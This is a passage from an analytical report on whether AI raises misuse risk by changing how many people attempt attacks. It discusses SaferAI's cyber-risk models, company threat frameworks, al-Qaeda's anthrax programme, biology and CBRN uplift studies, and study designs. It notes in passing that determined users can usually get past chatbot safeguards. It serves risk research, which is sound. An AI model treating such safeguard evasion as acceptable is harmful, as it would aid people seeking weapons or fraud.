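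Success rates are also misleading when AI leads more people to attempt attacks. Suppose that without AI, 100 people would try and two would succeed. If AI didn't improve their chances but drew in 300 novices, 1% of whom succeeded, there would be five successes instead of two, even though the average success rate would fall from 2% to 1.25%. Police who saw only that a larger share of attacks was failing might conclude that the problem was shrinking.

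The chance of success can also affect how many people try. Suppose someone would gain $100,000 from a successful fraud and considers the effort and the risk of prison equivalent to losing $3,000. At a 2% chance of success, the attempt would gain him $2,000 on average, so he doesn't try. At 4%, it would gain him $4,000, so he does. His preferences are the same in both cases. A study would record the improvement in his ability purely as enabling, but it also led him to attempt the fraud.

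### SaferAI's cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, estimates all four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. It first estimates the yearly damage if AI gave attackers no real help, then the damage if they had the best AI of 2025 and if they had an AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

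Nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the number of criminals, so the researchers asked experts. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and they rated only one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people uses ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists for the other eight scenarios.

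The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of 2025. To find out which factor contributed most, the researchers compared logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In the example above with six successes, the number of actors doubles and the average success rate rises from 2% to 3%, so successes triple. The number of actors therefore accounts for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase, and the success rate for the other 37%.

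No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the same factor could be crucial in one and unimportant in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. If these estimates are roughly right, studies that measure only success miss a large part of the risk in some kinds of attack.

These estimates may be wrong, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. If the experts' estimates are more accurate, the eight scenarios that rely on Claude probably understate the factors that depend most on intention.

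The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as they considered more capable AI. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas a quantity has no such ceiling. For instance, they put the chance of breaking into the firm's network at 60% without AI, so no expert could expect AI to raise it by more than two thirds, but an expert could predict ten times as many gangs. The quantities also included the damage per attack, which depends on much besides what the attackers want. The wider disagreement about quantities therefore doesn't necessarily show that intentions are harder to forecast than abilities.

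### Why experts expected more attackers

The experts' reasons are more informative than their numbers. The ransomware scenario started from a baseline of about 200 gangs. Some experts thought AI would let new gangs form independently, perhaps using old, public ransomware code, especially in countries where the law is weak. Others thought more of the existing 200 would turn to this kind of attack.

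The sceptics answered that the main barrier is not technical. Most such gangs work as affiliates of a larger ransomware operation, which has to accept them first. One well-known operation, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. A gang also needs a reputation, so that victims take its threats seriously. AI doesn't get a gang accepted as an affiliate or give it a reputation.

The experts expected AI to let each gang attempt more attacks by speeding up the slowest technical work, such as finding weaknesses in a firm's software. But some asked whether gangs would want to attack much more often, since that would attract attention. This was the main point where the experts discussed what attackers want.

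The other arguments are about feasibility, so they cover activation but not persuasion. The published summary contains no suggestion that a conversation with an AI might make someone want to extort money. That omission may be reasonable for ransomware, because many people already want money.

"More actors" in a scenario also does not always mean more criminals overall. If a gang switches from stealing data to ransomware, the ransomware scenario gains an actor and the data-theft scenario loses one. The gang still intends to extort money and has only changed its method. Adding up the gains across scenarios without subtracting the losses would count such switches as new crime.

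Murray and colleagues considered making intent a separate dimension of their scenarios, but decided they could infer it from the type of attacker and the type of attack. That works for a ransomware gang. But it fixes the intent within each scenario, so a change of intent can be represented only as a move from one scenario to another.

The researchers checked whether AI leads gangs to go after bigger victims by comparing estimates for small and large targets. If it does, the number of gangs attacking large firms should rise. The estimates showed little increase for ransomware against large firms. For sabotage of the electricity grid, the estimated number of attackers targeting large utilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones. That could be goal change, with groups adopting a larger aim, or activation of groups that had always wanted to hit a large utility. Most of these estimates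 came from Claude, and neither Claude nor the researchers had any record of what the groups had wanted before.

The method has most trouble with attacks that nobody currently attempts. Murray and colleagues' example is unskilled hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody attempts an attack without AI, multiplying the number of actors by any amount still gives zero. Someone would have to estimate the number of new actors directly, which the researchers describe as a different problem from estimating how much an existing number will change.

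The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined people can usually get around a chatbot's safeguards. But entrants are likely to include less determined people, some of whom may stop at the first refusal. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That factor would need to be lower for someone acting on a whim than for an established gang.

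### Motive in company frameworks

Most companies that build leading AI systems publish frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model, but they do not estimate the number of attackers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of attackers in twelve companies' frameworks as of April 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

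Nearly all the descriptions of attackers concern skill or resources. Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors", and Microsoft to experts with doctoral-level education. The start-up Magic gives the most specific description: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe the attackers in either area.

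A few of the words in these threat models imply a motive. Magic describes a "malicious" undergraduate, G42 mentions a "determined actor", OpenAI refers to terrorists, and Meta wants its tests to represent "incentivized adversaries". These phrases assume the motive and don't indicate how many people have it or whether access to the system would lead more people to have it.

Zhang thinks descriptions of attackers are too vague and proposes specifying six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Evaluators would set an attacker's profile before testing a model, much as medical researchers publish a plan before a trial. This would make studies easier to compare. But Zhang chose the attributes to describe what attackers can do, so they don't include motive.

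The attribute closest to intention is time, which runs from "impulsive" (less than 24 hours) to "enduring" (more than six months). AI can change what a person at each level could do. If AI cuts a two-month project to an afternoon, an impulsive person can finish it before the impulse passes. An evaluator who had ruled out impulsive attackers because the project took too long would have to consider them again.

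The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar approach in its summary of malicious use. On biological and chemical weapons, it discusses whether AI could assist novices and how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds back "actors seeking to obtain them". These people already have the aim, and the open question is whether they can achieve it.

Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed a formula that explicitly accounts for intention, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in their companion paper on method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The formula multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Activation and goal change would affect the second term. Separating that term doesn't make it easier to estimate, but it does mean an evaluator has to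 write down a number.

The companies can reasonably defend assuming intent rather than studying it, because they can measure what their systems do but can't survey would-be terrorists. And if a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, it may seem enough to assume that somebody will try.

Assuming a fixed number of attempts is safe only when at least one success is already likely. With 100 attempts and a 2% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Doubling the attempts raises it to 98%, so the exact number makes little difference. But with five attempts and a 0.1% chance each, the chance of at least one success is about 0.5%, and doubling the attempts doubles it to about 1%. For rare catastrophes, the number of people who try therefore matters as much as their chance of success.

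### Is the intent to cause mass harm rare and stable?

The best reason for leaving intention out of a threat model would be that AI doesn't change what people intend. According to this argument, very few people want to kill on a large scale, and those who do have deep ideological or personal reasons that a new tool neither creates nor removes. The numbers of actors and attempts would then be the same with and without AI. Any increase in risk would come from attempts succeeding more often or doing more damage, so a study with a fixed goal would measure what matters.

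The argument depends on intent being stable, but intent can be rare without being stable. If ten people in the world have such an intention, ten more people forming it would double the risk. Rare traits may also be more sensitive to small influences. In the bell-curve example from the first section, a small increase in everyone's hostility raises the number of people more than two standard deviations above the original average by 26%, more than three by 38%, and more than four by 52%.

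The record of past attacks can't settle the matter either. Murray and colleagues note in the companion paper that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. If a certain kind of attack has not succeeded in thirty years, then by a standard rule of thumb we can be 95% confident that the rate is below three in thirty years, or one every ten years.

But this bound applies to the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. One attempt a year with a 10% chance of success gives an average of one success every ten years, as do 100 attempts a year with a 0.1% chance each. If AI raised the chance of success to 10% in both cases, the first rate would stay at one every ten years, while the second would rise to ten a year. A history of few successes is therefore consistent with a few capable people or with many incapable ones. It is even weaker evidence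 about people who want to make an attempt but never have.

### Al-Qaeda and its enemy's warnings

Internal documents from terrorist groups are better evidence, because they sometimes record how an aim developed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes a message that a journalist found on a computer bought in Kabul. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then one of al-Qaeda's leaders, sent it in April 1999 to the head of the group's military committee. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying aloud that such weapons were easy to make.

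The message describes two of the five routes. The warnings made al-Zawahiri notice an option, and they also made it seem feasible, which they could have done even if they were inaccurate. He was writing privately to a colleague, so he had little reason to invent the story for public effect, though he may have simplified how the idea arose.

He did not say which warnings he meant. They may have included one from November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to illustrate the threat of a biological attack on Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up later in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former CIA director, gave a different account, in which al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

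Al-Qaeda's wider aim appears to have been older than its biological programme. In 1998, a year before al-Zawahiri's message, Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. Cohen's broadcast came before that statement, so American warnings could have influenced it. But al-Qaeda was already committed to killing large numbers of people. If goals are defined by the kind and scale of harm intended, the warnings seem to have suggested a new means to an existing goal without changing the goal itself.

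The new means became a lasting project. Al-Qaeda started the programme in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, which suggests a trial more than a settled decision. But when its first scientist disappointed al-Zawahiri, the group replaced him, and after the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 his successor tried to restart the work in Indonesia. By then at least some members had an intention in Bratman's sense, one that survived setbacks and guided further plans.

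### Attention hazards

Al-Zawahiri described an example of what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an attention hazard, a risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm must choose among countless ways to do it, and public concern about one of them narrows the search. The better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

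Publishing a detailed threat model, including who might do what and with what chance of success, could change how many people try. Secrecy is not a simple solution. Bostrom thinks that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make it more attractive, and an AI system that conspicuously refuses to discuss one topic could have the same effect.

An attention hazard does not always increase harm, however. Suppose a group has a one-in-two chance of killing ten people with a familiar weapon, for an average of five deaths. Warnings persuade it to pursue an unfamiliar weapon instead, which would kill 1,000 people but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. The average falls to one death. If AI then raised the chance of success to one in a hundred, the average would rise to ten. Under these invented numbers, the warnings increase average deaths only if AI makes the unfamiliar weapon likely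 enough to work. A model that treats intention and ability separately would not capture this interaction.

### Groups that kept to familiar weapons

Al-Qaeda may be a poor guide to other groups. For decades, government warnings, news reports and novels have introduced a very large audience to exotic weapons, but hardly anyone has tried to use them, and most terrorists have kept to guns and bombs. Al-Qaeda's own biological programme produced no attack, and the group used hijacked airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people in September 2001. This record is the best historical support for treating intentions as stable.

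Aum Shinrikyo is an exception that supports part of the same argument. The cult had money and technical resources, but its 1993 attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo failed. It then carried out nerve gas attacks in 1994 and 1995. Its members changed their method but kept their aim, as we would expect if their intention did not depend on any one weapon.

Most groups may have kept to familiar weapons because they wanted no others. Bombs may have served their purposes, or they may have feared losing supporters. If so, a more capable tool would change little. Alternatively, they may have wanted other weapons but dismissed the idea because they thought they would fail. Pita and Gunaratna argue that small independent cells had little prospect of assembling the expertise for a biological weapon. A cell that gave up the idea for that reason could reconsider if its members came to believe that AI supplied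 the expertise, whether or not it did.

These two explanations make the same predictions about the past but different ones about the future. Choosing between them would require more documents like al-Zawahiri's message, especially from groups that considered an unfamiliar weapon and wrote down why they rejected it.

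## What do uplift studies reveal about intention?

Researchers run uplift studies to test whether AI supplies expertise people lack, comparing how well they do an assigned task with and without AI. Companies and governments increasingly use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release. Two studies from February 2026, both using biology tasks with possible harmful uses, illustrate how the method works and how little it can reveal about what people want to do.

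### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience for the study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, given only the goal of each.

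Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. But the trial was also too small to rule out a sizable benefit, because the researchers had expected completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

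In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 did programming tasks, either with AI or with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. This looks like an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, but the improvement is large either way.

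*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, interprets the two studies as suggesting that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is reasonable, but bad advice from the AI also explains part of the laboratory result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks. At one stage of the trial, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 29 of them had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so repeating the trial could show more uplift.

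In a larger study from July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had 527 non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either an unreleased AI model or an ordinary search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Plans written with the model were clearly better for one of the four kinds of weapon, which was not the biological one. Amazon, which ran the study with a consultancy, added safeguards and reports that the model no longer passed the study's threshold when retested. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are only experts' guesses about what would have worked.

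### What an assigned goal removes

In all three studies, the researchers decided what participants would try to do, so participants chose only the means, in Bratman's terms, and not the end. Active Site paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were hourly staff who earned nothing extra for doing well. Gupta and colleagues also assigned the motive, giving each participant a target, a weapon, a budget and about a page on the attacker's life, radicalisation and reasons.

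Giving everyone the same task is a sensible way to measure ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) focuses on human performance and treats selection and dropping out as threats to a trial's validity. In a study of intention, however, the outcomes to measure are who takes up a project and who drops it.

A trial that pays every participant cannot identify the few people who would spend 156 hours in a laboratory for no pay. Pay also keeps people going when they would otherwise have given up. In the Active Site trial, 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, although hardly any completed the core tasks. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that incentives may dramatically affect how participants perform. The Active Site trial also could not show whether early success makes people more ambitious,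 because someone who did well at the first task could only go on to the next one on the list.

Participants had only a little choice: they could decide whether and when to start a task once it was open to them. A larger share of the AI group started tasks. They also got further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Ajzen's theory would predict this if AI made people feel more capable. But everyone had already agreed to do the tasks, and AI may simply have helped people work out how to begin.

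The participants' changing opinions complicate this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. If would-be attackers react similarly, AI's reputation may encourage some people to plan an attack, and using it may then discourage them. However, Zhang and colleagues' participants were more confident in their answers with AI than without it at every stage. The tasks may explain the difference, since a failed experiment is harder to overlook than a wrong answer on a screen.

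### The bias can run either way

Uplift studies that assign participants a goal can underestimate how dangerous AI is. Suppose a trial pays people to work towards an assigned goal, and 10% succeed whether or not they have AI. Suppose also that without pay, 20% of those who start would keep going with the internet alone and 40% would keep going with AI, because it gets them past the discouraging first steps. If 10% of those who keep going succeed, 2% of those who start would succeed without AI and 4% would succeed with it. AI would double the number of successes, but the paid trial would show no effect.

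A paid trial can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Suppose instead that AI doubles success in the paid trial from 10% to 20%, but its mistakes frustrate unpaid people, and only 20% of them persist instead of 40%. The overall success rate among unpaid people is then 4% with or without AI. These figures are invented, but access to AI can reduce effort. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 university students who could decide how hard to work. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor reduced activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations, and grades fell too. The students may have relied on the tutor instead of doing the work, which is different from giving up, but a trial that fixed how long they studied would have missed the drop in activity.

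Both examples leave out people who start because of AI and people whom AI talks out of starting. These groups would change the number of actors in the risk equation, which an uplift study holds fixed.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later laboratory trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If all the risk came from a fixed number of novices, we would expect it to rise about fivefold. The forecasters evidently thought much of the risk came from elsewhere, and the question included laboratory accidents. Their answers don't show whether they expected more people to try to cause an outbreak.

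### Letting people choose the task

Researchers could study intention by offering participants a list of projects, from easy to very hard, all at the same hourly rate. They would tell a randomly chosen half that they could use AI, then record which project each person picked and when they stopped. If AI makes people more ambitious, those with AI should pick harder projects. To test whether early success matters, the researchers could also give some people, chosen at random, an easier first project, so that success depended partly on luck, and then see what people chose next.

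A list of projects gives every participant the same ideas, so this design cannot show whether AI would have suggested them. Success rates are also hard to compare, because people with AI may choose harder projects and so fail more often even though AI helps them. METR had a similar problem when developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that it is also becoming harder to find people willing to go without AI. Another post, *Cyborg evals*, proposes comparing people who have today's AI with people who have the next generation. That would measure what a new model adds, but it would miss any new aims people took up when they first got AI, because those people would be equally likely to be in either group.

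Researchers cannot put a real fraud or a weapon on the list. This design is therefore much better suited to studying ambition than harm.

### Recording wishes and plans

Researchers could instead ask people what they would like to happen over the next few months and what they have decided to do, then randomly give some of them AI and ask again later. If AI mainly enables existing plans, more of those plans should succeed. If it activates wishes, more of the things people had only wished for should become plans. If it changes goals, people with AI should have more aims that were on neither list. The group without AI is essential because people also think of new projects without it.

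Asking people about their intentions could affect their answers. Some users of Choi and colleagues' focus assistant said typing a goal helped them commit to it. If answering a survey does the same, it could turn wishes into plans in both groups and hide part of AI's effect. People also forget half-formed wishes and will rarely admit to criminal ones.

If a participant admitted to planning an attack, the researchers might have to warn the police or the intended victim. So they could not honestly promise complete confidentiality, and a participant who knew that would have even less reason to be frank. Anonymous answers would avoid the problem, but the researchers would still need a way to link each person's first and second answers.

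### Staggered releases

Companies often release a feature to some users or countries before others, which creates a natural experiment. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* they list natural experiments and phased rollouts among the solutions to the field's problems. Suppose one country gets a feature in March and a similar country gets it in June. Between those months, reports of some offence rise from 10 to 14 per million people in the first country and from 10 to 12 in the second. If the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, the feature accounts for two of the four additional reports per million.

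This design lets researchers observe the real behaviour of people who never signed up for a study. But companies may release a feature first where they expect it to be popular, and those places may already have been changing faster. Choosing the release order at random would solve this, but people in the second country could still read about the feature, so any effect of learning about a new option could appear in both places at once. Police figures, like the data on booter attacks, count offences rather than offenders.

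A company can reasonably stagger a release it already thinks is safe. It would be much harder to justify releasing a feature it expected to draw people into serious harm, or withholding a safeguard from half its users, in order to measure the effect.

### Usage logs

AI companies have records of enormous numbers of conversations. They can use software to sort these into categories and show researchers only the totals, so nobody reads an individual user's chats. Researchers could then see whether people who begin with modest requests move on to larger or more harmful ones, and whether this becomes more common after a new model comes out.

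Sorting errors are a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 shows a new harmful plan, and the software catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If the real cases doubled, the number of flagged conversations would rise by only 8%, from about 1,090 to 1,180. A slight change in how people phrase innocent questions could cause the same rise. Checking the flagged conversations by hand would help, but would reduce privacy.

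Logs also don't show what a person wanted beforehand or would have done without AI. Users may not have expected a company to study their intentions, even in aggregate. If researchers can see only totals, they may learn that some users are planning violence but be unable to warn anyone.

### Small wrongs in place of serious ones

Experiments on petty cheating, such as the die-roll task, avoid most of these difficulties, because researchers can randomly assign people to use the AI and see who cheats. They could extend the task by asking people beforehand how tempted they are, or by taking the AI away and seeing who keeps cheating.

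Petty cheating is a poor guide to serious crime. Researchers could partly address this weakness by testing increasingly serious wrongdoing, such as inflating a score, taking money from another participant and taking money from a charity. If AI's effect shrank steadily as the acts became worse, that would be some reason to expect a small effect on serious crime, though people who commit serious crimes may respond differently from everyone else.

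Researchers still have to keep any losses small, compensate anyone who loses money, and explain the experiment afterwards. They therefore cannot test the acts that would be most useful for predicting serious harm.

### How many people would it take?

Even an ethical and well-designed experiment needs enough participants. Its power is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If a share *p*₁ of people make a harmful choice without AI and a share *p*₂ make it with AI, the number needed in each group is approximately

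*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power. The table shows what it takes to detect a doubling.

| Without AI | With AI | People needed per group | Expected harmful choices, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
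| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

The last column hardly changes because detecting a doubling depends on how many people make the harmful choice. Researchers need roughly 24 of them in the group without AI, however many people they have to recruit to find them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the first sample size to about 3,900 per group and the last to about 400,000.

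The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 55 people in each group, a study could reliably detect an increase in a 1% rate only if AI raised it to about 15%. The largest study, with nearly 5,000 people, would be just big enough to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

Given these numbers, a trial of ordinary volunteers can't directly test whether AI doubles a rare and serious intention. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, according to METR (2026). Much of that cost was fixed, and an online experiment would cost far less per person, but recruiting 470,000 people would still be a huge undertaking. People with harmful plans are also unlikely to volunteer. If they were half as likely as others to take part, the trial would need about twice as many people.

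A trial of this size would also pose an ethical problem. If AI did raise the rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the trial would lead about 24 more people to choose serious harm. Recruiting people with violent grievances would require fewer participants, but it would give a capable AI system to the people most likely to misuse it.

A small trial in which nobody forms a harmful plan is therefore only weak reassurance. Even if none of the 77 people with AI in the laboratory trial had formed one, the true rate among people like them could still have been nearly 4%. This figure comes from the same rule of thumb used to cap the estimated rate of past attacks.

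Large effects and common behaviour are much easier to study. The die-roll experiments needed only a few hundred people because the dial had such a large effect. Usage logs and staggered releases can cover millions of people, though they have the weaknesses described above.

Researchers could also use a scale to measure how willing people are to act, instead of waiting for rare choices. About 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect an average shift of *d* = 0.1. Detecting the same shift by counting the people above the threshold for acting would take about 95,000 per group in the earlier bell-curve example. Using the smaller sample instead relies on the same assumption as that example, that AI shifts the most hostile people as much as everyone else. Researchers could check whether the effect differs among moderately hostile volunteers, but the smaller trial would include only a handful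 of people near the threshold.
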